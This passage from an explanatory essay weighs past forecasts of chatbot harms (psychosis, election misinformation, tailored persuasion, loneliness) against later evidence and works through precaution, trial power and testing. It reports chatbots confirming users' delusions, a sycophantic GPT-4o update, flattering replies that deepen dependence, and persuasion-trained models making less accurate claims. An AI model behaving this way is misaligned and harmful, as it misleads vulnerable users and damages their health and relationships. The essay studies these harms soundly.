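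A support group called the Human Line Project has collected many more accounts. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). About half came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide. The clinicians worked in pairs who agreed about delusions in 71% of cases, and a third clinician settled disagreements. Short accounts written months later often don't show how firmly someone held a belief.

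These accounts fit both versions of the mechanism. Among the 102 people with delusions, 47 believed that AI was conscious, which is consistent with Østergaard's point about realism. But relatives were asked on their form whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive, which may have prompted some of those answers. And because everyone who filled in a form wanted to report harm, the accounts can't show how common such harm is. Morrin and colleagues present the accounts as an early signal, not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

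Health records avoid some of this selection. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 whose psychosis was linked to using a chatbot, or about one patient in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). For 61% of them, it was a first episode. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases, and in another 21% the delusion was about the chatbot. That leaves about four patients in whom the chatbot might have set off new symptoms.

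The search also found 28 other patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. Delusions about radio and television followed the same pattern, so a delusion about ChatGPT is not by itself evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

A team that included Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark. The notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbots, and 11 of these cases involved delusions. The notes of 32 patients described uses that might help, such as companionship or learning about an illness. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, so the counts of harmful and helpful use could both be much too low.

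The earlier figure, that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

That weekly share is more than five times the share of Vanderbilt's psychiatric patients who had chatbot-linked psychosis over more than three years. But OpenAI counted signs of illness regardless of their cause. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's share, so the company would have found many users with such signs even if its product had no effect.

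Clinicians' impressions differ too. The Vanderbilt team started its search after seeing a rise in patients with delusions related to AI. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous had expected a surge of patients after reading the news, but he said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it didn't happen.

The timing of the cases gives some support for a causal effect. In most of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But the company also introduced memory across conversations that month, so the timing can't separate the effect of sycophancy from that of memory. News coverage also surged that summer, and the support group began collecting accounts in August. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of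 GPT-4o in May 2024, but far more people were using chatbots by then. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and 900 million weekly users three years later.

People may also turn to chatbots because they are already becoming ill. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. The chatbot may then make the illness worse, and a health record seldom shows how much the illness led to the chatbot use and how much the chatbot use worsened the illness.

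Experiments so far have mostly tested chatbots, not their users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, researchers simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts and found that chatbots reinforced these to varying degrees. The first step of the mechanism, that chatbots sometimes confirm delusions, is therefore well supported, but nobody has measured in a trial how this affects a person at risk. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was uninteresting until someone tested it.

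His forecast scores well on the first question, at least in the weaker form that chatbots make some people's delusions worse. It also scores fairly well on mechanism, although later researchers put more weight on the chatbot agreeing with the user than on the strangeness of talking to a machine. He did not estimate the size of the harm, so nobody can score that part.

The fourth question is hard to answer. Only 11 of the 185 accounts mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but the relatives' form had no question about earlier diagnoses. Anyone who becomes psychotic, including the Danish student, can also be called prone to psychosis afterwards. To test this part of the forecast, researchers would have to assess people's vulnerability before any of them became ill, and then see who did. There is also little evidence about teenagers, since only 13 of the 185 accounts concerned someone under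 18.

### Elections and misinformation

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. It linked the risk to AI-generated content and to the many elections due in that period. The reasoning is that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, so propagandists publish more of it, more voters see and believe it, and some of them vote differently.

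Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already answered this argument in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They considered the fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They answered the first by arguing that false stories were already plentiful before AI, and that most people see few of them because they aren't looking for them. A small group of highly motivated people consumes most misinformation, and they already have as much as they want. They answered the second by arguing that propagandists could already make convincing fakes with ordinary photo editing, and often succeeded with crude ones.

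This too was an argument from mechanism, based on research on social media and news, but it needed only one broken step.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral AI-generated fakes during the 2024 British general election, and 11 during that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.

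In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from a database kept by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a candidate's speech. For the deceptive cases, they argued that someone could have made a similar fake cheaply without AI.

These counts cover only the fakes that someone noticed, Meta has an interest in a low figure, and none of the three measured whether anyone changed their vote. But the people looking for misinformation found little, and they should have noticed if there had been a lot.

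Some of the feared incidents did happen. In January 2024, thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote, so the video probably did not change the result, though it could have mattered in a close election.

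AI may also help propagandists look credible, which has little to do with how much they publish. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, with papers, an index and real experts who had never agreed to be listed. Its posts reached few people. The operation suggests that an assessor who only counts fakes could miss an important one, though it wasn't a test of the election forecast.

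The forecast also overlooked the harm done when politicians dismiss genuine pictures as fake, which they can do once people know that AI can produce realistic ones. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made with AI.

The prediction that AI would swamp elections failed in 2024, mainly because it overestimated the scale. Simon and colleagues were right about the outcome, but the low count of viral fakes doesn't confirm their explanation that extra misinformation would find no audience. The count would also be low if propagandists made few fakes or if platforms removed them early. Video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so the forecast's failure that year is weaker evidence about the next election than about the last one.

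### Messages tailored to the individual

The third fear that Simon and colleagues discussed was that AI would write a different message for each person. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had raised a version of it in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he worried about models spreading disinformation in one-to-one conversations. The precedent in older media was targeted advertising on social media, especially by Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed to match political advertisements to voters' personalities. Researchers never established that its methods changed many votes, so Simon and colleagues doubted that tailoring by AI would add much.

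Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Most of them talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

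The models did change people's minds, and more than a third of the effect remained after a month. Tailoring contributed very little to the overall effect. The researchers tried giving the model information about the person and training it to use it, but these methods added less than half a point on average, which would be under a twentieth of a ten-point change.

Other changes mattered far more. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

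Earlier results on personalised messages had been mixed. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), 8,587 people saw messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to a person's characteristics were not significantly more persuasive than general ones. But *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found an effect in short debates, in an experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 knew such things as the other person's age, education and politics, it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human debater. Without this information, it was not significantly more persuasive than the humans.

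That is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks, because the comparison that matters is between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. One version's result can be significant and the other's not, even if the difference between them is small or uncertain. With only 900 people spread over several conditions, the estimate of that difference is rough. The much larger experiments of 2025 are a better guide to its size.

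*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real campaigns. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, people talked to a model that supported one of the candidates. In the American experiment, a model that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The models persuaded mainly by offering evidence and factual claims, some of which were false. They were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

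Whether the forecast was right depends partly on what counts as tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message of about 200 words. A model that answers a person's latest objection is adapting to that person, even if it doesn't know their age or how they vote. The forecast was partly right if tailoring includes this kind of adaptation, but mostly wrong if it means only using a personal profile.

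A legislator who believed the narrow version might ban political chatbots from using personal data. The ban could be worthwhile to protect privacy, but the experiments suggest it would leave most of the persuasion in place. Checking how the models support their claims would address much more of it.

All of these experiments also used volunteers, whereas a voter outside a study can close the chat after the first sentence. The results are good evidence of which features make a chatbot persuasive, but weaker evidence of how many votes it would change.

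### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, made a similar forecast to the official's in *Alone Together* (2011). She warned that sociable machines offer companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people who get used to this may come to find each other too much trouble. Prinstein and other assessors raised the same worry again in 2025, but the first trials of chatbots already had results by then, so only Turkle's warning clearly came before the evidence.

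The first experiments seemed to contradict the forecast. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. The improvement was about as large as after talking to another person, and larger than after watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the improvement. People also felt less lonely when they used a companion every day for a week.

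Li and colleagues describe this result as a momentary reduction in loneliness. A person can feel better after every conversation and still be no less lonely a year later. Turkle warned about what happens to other relationships over time, which a week is too short to show.

In a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

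The first version of the paper reported that some of these conditions had an effect. For example, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier. In the updated analysis, none of the conditions had a significant effect, so an assessor who relied on the first version would be citing effects the researchers no longer report.

The paper's most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures. This is only an association, because participants chose how long to talk. Random assignment to a voice or a topic can't show whether heavy use made them lonelier, and the trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot.

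Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include such a group in the word-game trial mentioned earlier. They asked 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the forecast, and they found no harm on average. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. Participants also used the chatbot for only a sixth of the time that the official's forecast assumes, which is unlikely to displace an afternoon with friends.

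There is better evidence for harm by a different route, sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), people discussed an interpersonal conflict, some of them with an AI that took their side. Those people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the agreeable replies as better. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), mentioned earlier, found that sycophantic AI affected people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

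Both studies concern friendships themselves, whereas the displacement forecast is about how people spend their time. Neither study shows that agreeable chatbots make people lonely, since an intention not to apologise may not last, and people can be dissatisfied with friends without losing them. But if later trials confirm these effects, Turkle will have been closer to the truth than the official, because she thought easy company would change what people want from each other even if it took up little time.

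The trials by Fang, Guingrich and their colleagues recruited adults, so they can't show what an hour a day does to a 14-year-old. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that research on the short- and long-term effects on adolescents still lags behind the products. Teenagers might respond more strongly than adults to a product that agrees with them, because they are still learning how to handle disagreements. But they also see their friends at school every day, which might protect them.

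The forecast that companion chatbots make people lonelier has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Randomised studies have found brief relief from loneliness, no average effect over a few weeks of light use, and some damage to how people approach their relationships. There is also evidence that heavy users are lonelier, but these people chose to use chatbots heavily, and loneliness may have led them to do so.

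### What the four cases have in common

| Forecast | Did the harm occur? | By the named mechanism? | At the expected size? | In the expected people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots will feed delusions (2023) | Probably, as a worsening of existing symptoms; new illness is unproven | Partly: chatbots do confirm delusions, but no trial has tested the effect on patients | No size given; recorded cases are rare | Probably, but "prone to psychosis" is hard to test afterwards |
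| AI will swamp elections with misinformation (2023–24) | Not in 2024, apart from single incidents | No sign of a flood | Much smaller | No: there is no evidence that voters in general were affected |
| AI will persuade by tailoring messages (2023) | Yes, in experiments | Mostly not: factual claims and training for persuasion matter more | Tailoring adds less than half a point out of 100 | No particular group named |
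| Companion chatbots will make people lonelier (2011, 2025) | Undecided: brief relief, and no average effect of light use | Displacement untested at heavy use; some evidence for agreement | Untested | Untested in teenagers |

Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate. The rate would also depend on how one counts successes, since the forecast about persuasion succeeded on the first question and mostly failed on the second.

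The forecast about delusions did best, but it also made the most modest claim. Østergaard said that some vulnerable people could develop delusions, and with hundreds of millions of users, a few cases were enough to make him right. The election forecast would have been right only if whole electorates had been affected. Predicting that some harm will occur is easier than predicting the net effect on a population, so Østergaard would have had an advantage even if he had understood the technology no better than the experts who worried about elections.

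He had also tried the product. Anyone using a chatbot in 2023 could observe the behaviour he was worried about, and testers later confirmed it. The forecasts about elections and tailoring depended more on how audiences respond, and research on older media already gave them little support. Studies had found that most people see little misinformation, and the evidence that targeted advertising changes votes was weak. An assessor grading those two steps in 2023 would have called them disputed at best. Simon and colleagues made roughly that assessment, and their forecast was more accurate.

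Even the more successful forecasts were least reliable about how the harms would occur. Chatbots persuaded people mainly by packing in factual claims, and they may harm friendships more by agreeing with users than by taking up their time. Researchers found both mechanisms by varying one feature of a chatbot at a time and measuring the effects on users, rather than by reasoning about feeds or advertisements.

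## Decide what to do before outcome data exist, and test the forecast

The official must advise on the companion chatbot before anyone has measured its effect on teenagers' loneliness. The advice depends on how likely the forecast is to be true and on the burdens each possible measure would impose. People often confuse these two questions, and may then feel obliged to claim that research has proved the harm if they want a safeguard, or to oppose the safeguard if they doubt the proof.

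### How likely a harm has to be

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would cost 10 units if it happened, and that the company could prevent it by no longer messaging teenagers who have been away for a day. This safeguard costs 1 unit, mostly in lost revenue. If the probability of the harm is *p*, the safeguard prevents an expected harm of 10*p*, so it is worth adopting when *p* is above 10%. A ban that costs 6 units is worth adopting only above 60%. In general, a measure that fully prevents a harm is worth its cost when

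$$p > \frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{size of the harm}}$$

Five steps at 80% each gave the official's forecast a probability of 33%, and the disputed evidence on displacement is a reason to lower it slightly. At 30%, the forecast supports the safeguard but not the ban. The official can recommend the safeguard while saying openly that the forecast is probably wrong.

Few measures prevent the whole of a harm. According to The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), a review for a British funder, proposals for helping young people control their screen use range from tools for changing individual habits to school policies, and many have uneven evidence behind them. If the safeguard would prevent only 40% of the harm, it saves 4 units instead of 10 and needs a probability above 25%. The official should then judge the ban by what it adds to the safeguard:

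| Choice | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented if the forecast is true | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully effective safeguard instead of nothing | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Partly effective safeguard instead of nothing | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Ban instead of nothing | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Ban instead of the partly effective safeguard | 5 | 6 | 83% |

Daniel Steel, who devised comparative process tracing, has also written a book defending the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harms before science has established them. He says decision-makers must prefer less costly precautions to more costly ones, according to *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The last row of the table applies a similar test.

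The units are the weak point of this calculation. An official who counts the harm as 20 units instead of 10 would need only a 30% chance of harm to justify the ban, so the same forecast would fall right on the threshold. But writing the numbers down lets two officials see whether they disagree about how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

A disagreement about the burden of proof may explain some of the conflicting advice on social media that Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined. The US Surgeon General's office found too little evidence to conclude that the platforms are safe enough for young people, and recommended further limits on access. The National Academies found that research does not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and cautioned against measures aimed at everyone. Both findings could be correct, since research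 may have established neither safety nor harm.

### Osimani's argument about evidence of harm

Medical researchers usually rank randomised trials above other comparative studies, and both above reasoning from mechanisms. In *Safety vs. efficacy assessment of pharmaceuticals* (2014), the philosopher Barbara Osimani argues that this ranking is better suited to judging whether a drug works than whether it does harm.

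Her strongest reason is that the worse a suspected harm is compared with the drug's benefit, the less probable it has to be before a regulator should act. If researchers suspect that a painkiller causes cancer, even a very low probability may be enough to justify withdrawing it. She also argues that people who look for harms should worry more about missing a real one than about raising a false alarm. Evidence of harm tends to build up gradually from weaker kinds of study, so for a time people have some evidence that a drug is harmful without knowing that it is.

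Osimani's example is paracetamol, which parents gave to children instead of aspirin after doctors linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the liver and brain. One study found that asthma became more common as paracetamol replaced aspirin, and that the rise levelled off in the 1990s, when paracetamol was already one of the most widely used painkillers. Another found more asthma in countries with higher paracetamol sales per person. Researchers also proposed seven biological pathways that might link paracetamol to asthma.

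Sceptics replied that illness could explain the link, because a child developing asthma may have more chest infections and fevers, and so receive more paracetamol. They wanted randomised trials before doctors changed their practice. McBride, a paediatrician, thought the evidence already justified a change, because the association was strong, appeared in different countries and age groups, and grew with the dose. He warned against giving paracetamol to children with asthma or at risk of it, and argued that any further evidence needed was evidence that the drug was safe.

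Researchers in New Zealand have since tested part of this suspicion. They randomly assigned 3,908 babies to receive paracetamol or ibuprofen whenever they needed medicine for fever or pain in their first year. CIDRAP's *Early Tylenol use does not raise eczema, bronchiolitis risk, randomized trial finds* reports that 16.2% of the paracetamol group and 15.4% of the ibuprofen group developed eczema. Bronchiolitis, a chest infection, affected 4.9% and 4.3% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

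The trial cannot yet show whether paracetamol affects asthma, because two-thirds of children who wheeze at three do not have asthma at six, according to the University of Auckland's *Paracetamol and ibuprofen safe in first year of life* (2026). The researchers will follow the children until they are six. Eczema and asthma are both allergic conditions, so the eczema result is weak evidence against McBride's view. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 fewer to 3.1 more cases per 100 babies on paracetamol than on ibuprofen, and three extra cases per 100 would be a substantial harm from a medicine that parents worldwide give to babies. The trial also had no placebo group, so it could not detect a harm that both drugs cause equally.

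McBride's advice may have been reasonable even if paracetamol turns out not to cause asthma, because many parents could have switched to ibuprofen with little downside. In the trial, neither drug caused a serious side effect.

An assessor should apply Osimani's argument only once. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel would count harms two or three times, because Steel wants precaution to guide both the scientists who assess a technology and the regulators who read their report. Suppose a forecaster thinks a harm has an 8% probability but reports 15% to be safe. An official with a threshold of 10% will adopt the safeguard, even though the forecaster's actual estimate is below the threshold. The threshold already accounts for how bad the harm would be, so the forecaster should report the actual estimate.

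### Restrictions have victims too

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong precautionary principle, which calls for regulation whenever harm is possible, forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a drug to protect patients from side effects also withholds it from patients it would have helped. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

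Spending money on a regulation may itself cause deaths. Sunstein cites estimates that a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. One study estimated that every $15 million spent on regulation causes one death, because the spending makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. On that estimate, the stricter limit would cause about 13 deaths a year. Sunstein acknowledges that researchers dispute both the effect and its size, and in the worst case the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year. So the stricter limit might have saved many lives, or caused a few more deaths than it prevented.

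The paracetamol case may involve a similar trap. Parents who switched from aspirin to paracetamol protected their children from Reye's syndrome but gave them the drug that McBride later suspected.

Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which hold that uncertainty does not justify refusing to regulate. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests that dislike its short-term costs, and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept a causal link. That may well be true of some critics, but it does not help an official estimate how many teenagers would lose something they value if a product were restricted.

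Suppose that banning the chatbot would cause 6 units of loss, 1 to the company and 5 to teenagers who benefit from the chatbot. An official who counted only the company's loss would set the threshold for a ban at 10%, so the 30% forecast would seem to justify a ban whose expected loss is twice the harm it is expected to prevent. This mistake is easy to make because bereaved parents testify at hearings, but a teenager who felt less lonely one evening because of the chatbot has no reason to.

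A ban may also harm different teenagers from those it protects. It could protect sociable teenagers from displacement while depriving isolated ones of comfort they value. Some of the isolated teenagers would move to a general-purpose chatbot, or to a companion from a company with fewer safeguards. The official should ask users what they would do without the product, and subtract the harm those substitutes would cause from the benefit of the ban.

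Stopping the daily messages puts most of the cost on the company. A teenager who wants to talk can still open the app.

### Minimum viable evidence

So far the official has taken the lack of evidence as given, but companies are partly responsible for it. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben and Nathan Matias, who runs a Cornell laboratory that studies technology and its users, propose a response they call "minimum viable evidence".

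According to the University of Cambridge's account of the researchers' argument, companies leave safety research to independent scientists, who lack the money and data to produce causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments find it harder to regulate, so companies have even less reason to pay for research. Designers and scientists also often have to prove that a technology causes harm before they are allowed to test ways of making it safer.

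Orben and Matias want researchers to test safer designs while still gathering evidence of harm. A panel would decide how much evidence is enough to begin testing. It could be made up of people from affected communities, members of the public, or experts in a "science court" that makes rapid assessments. The panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and was not open about its own safety tests.

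This lowers the threshold for a test but not for a ban. Suppose that a ban is the only measure available, that the official would otherwise leave the product alone, and that a test would show for certain whether the forecast is true, at a loss of 0.2 units. If it is true, the official can ban the chatbot, accepting a loss of 6 to prevent a harm of 10, for a net gain of 4. The test is worthwhile when 4*p* is above 0.2, which means *p* is above 5%. At 30%, it would be worth a loss of up to 1.2 units. Real tests are less conclusive and take months, during which the harm may continue, so the real threshold is higher, but it is still likely to be far below the 60% needed for a ban.

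The proposal would also give companies less to gain from secrecy. According to Matias, some executives have allegedly demanded causal evidence before committing substantial resources to safety research, while declining to fund the collection of that evidence. A test of a safer design can produce evidence of harm. If users of the safer version are less lonely, the original version was making people lonelier than it had to.

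Deciding before outcome data exist is also faster. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben writes that TikTok had 17.7 million monthly users in Britain two years after launching there. Orben also writes that funders support research on a technology only after concern about it has reached a critical level.

One objection is that secrecy is weak evidence of harm. Suppose 80% of companies with harmful chatbots would refuse to share data, and 60% of companies with harmless ones would also refuse because they worry about privacy or competitors. A refusal would then raise the probability of harm from 30% to only 36%. Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science* summarises advice to courts from Matias and his co-author Penney, who treat deliberate avoidance of research as evidence of negligence. Secrecy is more naturally used that way, because a company can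 be negligent about a product that happens to be safe.

A company that withholds data can also refuse to run the test, so unless the law compels cooperation, a lower threshold will achieve least with the companies that most need it. The panels could also be unrepresentative, because people who believe a product harmed them have more reason to join than satisfied users do. A new design may also cause harm. A chatbot that disagrees more often might drive away a suicidal boy, so the tests would need ethical review and a rule for stopping early.

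The proposal is compatible with Mansfield and colleagues' call for better methods as long as the panel requires less evidence to begin a test but doesn't lower the standard of the test. A series of quick, poor experiments would mostly give each side results to quote.

Orben wants action, but she does not let that affect how she describes the evidence. At a policy event in January 2025, where she thought she might be the most disliked person in the room, she told worried parents that researchers can identify some harms of social media but cannot say that it is the main reason children's mental health has worsened.

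### Start with the step most likely to fail

The official's forecast fails if any of its five steps fails, so the best checks to run first are cheap ones with a good chance of refuting it. Suppose a diary study costs £10,000 and has a 50% chance of refuting the forecast, while a six-month trial costs £200,000 and has a 60% chance. Running the diary study first costs £110,000 on average, because half the time the trial becomes unnecessary, compared with £204,000 for running the trial first.

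Researchers can test the first two steps with company records and diaries. Testing the fourth step, that the chatbot does not make up for what friends gave, requires an experiment.

The experiment can vary the chatbot's features instead of withholding the whole product. The company could randomly give each new user one of eight versions, with or without daily messages, with or without memory, and with or without a tendency to agree with the user. Every user helps to test all three features, because half of the users have each feature, and the other two features are equally common among users who have it and users who don't.

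Such an experiment does not measure the effect of the chatbot as a whole. If teenagers are equally lonely with all eight versions, the chatbot may still be making all of them lonelier, so testing the forecast as written also requires the waiting-list trial. The company should run the experiment on new users, because switching a feature off may not undo its effects on existing users. If loneliness spreads through groups of friends, the company should also assign versions by school.

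The experiment has to measure the harm itself, using an instrument that can detect it. In *Hollow Hunt for Harms* (2016), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga gives an example from antidepressant trials. Researchers usually score patients on the Hamilton scale, which has a single question about suicide. A patient with passing suicidal thoughts scores 3 out of 4 on that question. If a drug made those thoughts severe and constant, but the patient did not attempt suicide, the score would still be 3.

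A loneliness questionnaire could have the same kind of blind spot. A girl who has lost touch with her friends may truthfully answer that she has someone to talk to, meaning the chatbot, so the questions should refer specifically to people.

The official should also write down in advance what would count against the forecast. The New Zealand researchers did something similar. Before their trial began, they registered it in ANZCTR's *Paracetamol or Ibuprofen in the Primary Prevention of Asthma in Tamariki* as a test of asthma at age six, so they cannot now present eczema at age one as the question they set out to answer. For the chatbot, the official would name the questionnaire, the date, the groups to compare, and the results that would count as failure.

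### How many people a test needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power, a trial that compares two equal groups needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

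| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.15 | about 700 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |

Halving the difference a trial needs to detect quadruples the number of participants required. The word-game trial, with 183 participants, could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 but not one of 0.1.

Suppose that teenagers' loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The forecast rise of 3 points is then 0.15 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 700 teenagers per group to detect it. The official would do better with 1,570 per group, which is enough to detect a rise of 2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. The total of 3,140 teenagers is large for a university trial but less than 0.2% of the company's users. If teenagers with few friends are a fifth of the participants, the trial would need 7,850 per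 group to detect the same rise among them separately.

With 1,570 per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the result. The official could therefore fix these readings before the trial:

| Users' loneliness compared with the waiting list | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points higher | 3.6 to 6.4 higher | The forecast is right about the size of the harm |
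| 3 points higher | 1.6 to 4.4 higher | The chatbot makes users lonelier, but perhaps by less than 3 points |
| 1 point higher | 0.4 lower to 2.4 higher | The forecast is wrong, though a smaller harm is possible |
| 2 points lower | 0.6 to 3.4 lower | The chatbot makes users less lonely |

Rare harms require a different calculation. If 1,000 people use the chatbot and none of them suffers a particular harm, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a group of 1,000 would contain no cases about 5% of the time:

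$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

When a trial finds no cases, dividing 3 by the number of people in it gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of harm. A trial of 1,000 people with no cases is therefore little reassurance, because the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 6,000 victims among two million users. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the company would have to follow 300,000 users and find no cases.

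### Why trials miss harms

Stegenga argues that medical research systematically underestimates harms, partly because researchers design trials to detect benefits. Tsang and colleagues calculated the power of several published trials to detect serious harms. The trials had reported no significant ones, but their chance of detecting a real one was between 7% and 37%.

Many drug trials exclude people who are old, have other illnesses or take other drugs, and these are often the people a new drug is most likely to hurt. One large trial excluded anyone with a disorder that the investigator thought would put them at increased risk. An ethics committee might similarly keep teenagers with a history of psychosis out of a chatbot trial. That would protect them during the trial, but the company would go on serving them without any evidence about them.

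Trials are also often too short to detect harms. Methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, can slow children's growth by as much as 2 centimetres, but researchers found this only three years after treatment began. Trials can also miss harms when people leave early. Of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals, 47% gave no information about patients who withdrew because of adverse events. In a chatbot trial, the researchers should keep sending the questionnaire to teenagers who delete the app.

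Researchers can also make a harm look smaller by counting it together with other events. Stegenga argues that GlaxoSmithKline did this in a trial of its diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which critics suspected of causing heart disease. The main outcome included every death and hospital admission for any cardiovascular reason. Suppose a drug raises heart attacks from 20 to 30 per 1,000 patients, and each group also has 200 unrelated admissions per 1,000. Heart attacks rise by 50%, but the combined outcome rises by less than 5%, from 220 to 230.

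The cardiologist Steven Nissen identified 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, of which the manufacturer had published only seven. His combined analysis found 43% more cardiovascular events among patients on the drug. The manufacturer and the US Food and Drug Administration had already reached similar estimates but had not publicised them. Researchers still dispute the harm, and in 2013 the agency lifted some of its restrictions after a re-examination of one of the manufacturer's trials found no increase in heart attacks. If the data had been public from the start, researchers could have had this debate years earlier.

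According to Healy (2025), the American researcher Louis Lasagna tested thalidomide in 1960 for a company that hoped to sell it in the United States, and found it an effective sleeping pill with no side effects. Although the trial was randomised, it missed the nerve damage, agitation and suicidal feelings that thalidomide can cause, as well as the birth defects.

Stegenga thinks larger, longer and better-designed trials would catch more harms, so he is not arguing against randomisation. He also reports the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke's argument that non-randomised studies are more trustworthy for unexpected harms than for benefits, because a doctor who has never heard of a side effect cannot take it into account when deciding who gets the drug.

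That argument does not help with the loneliness forecast, because loneliness is one reason teenagers open a companion chatbot. The same problem arises with paracetamol if children who later develop asthma have more fevers. The argument would work better for a harm unrelated to why people use the product, such as eye strain.

### What reports from users add

Trials test only for harms that someone has already thought of. To find others, Orben and Matias want governments or charities to set up registries where the public can report harms from technology, as people already do for car crashes and polluted rivers. They also suggest adding information about AI's involvement to existing records, such as death records.

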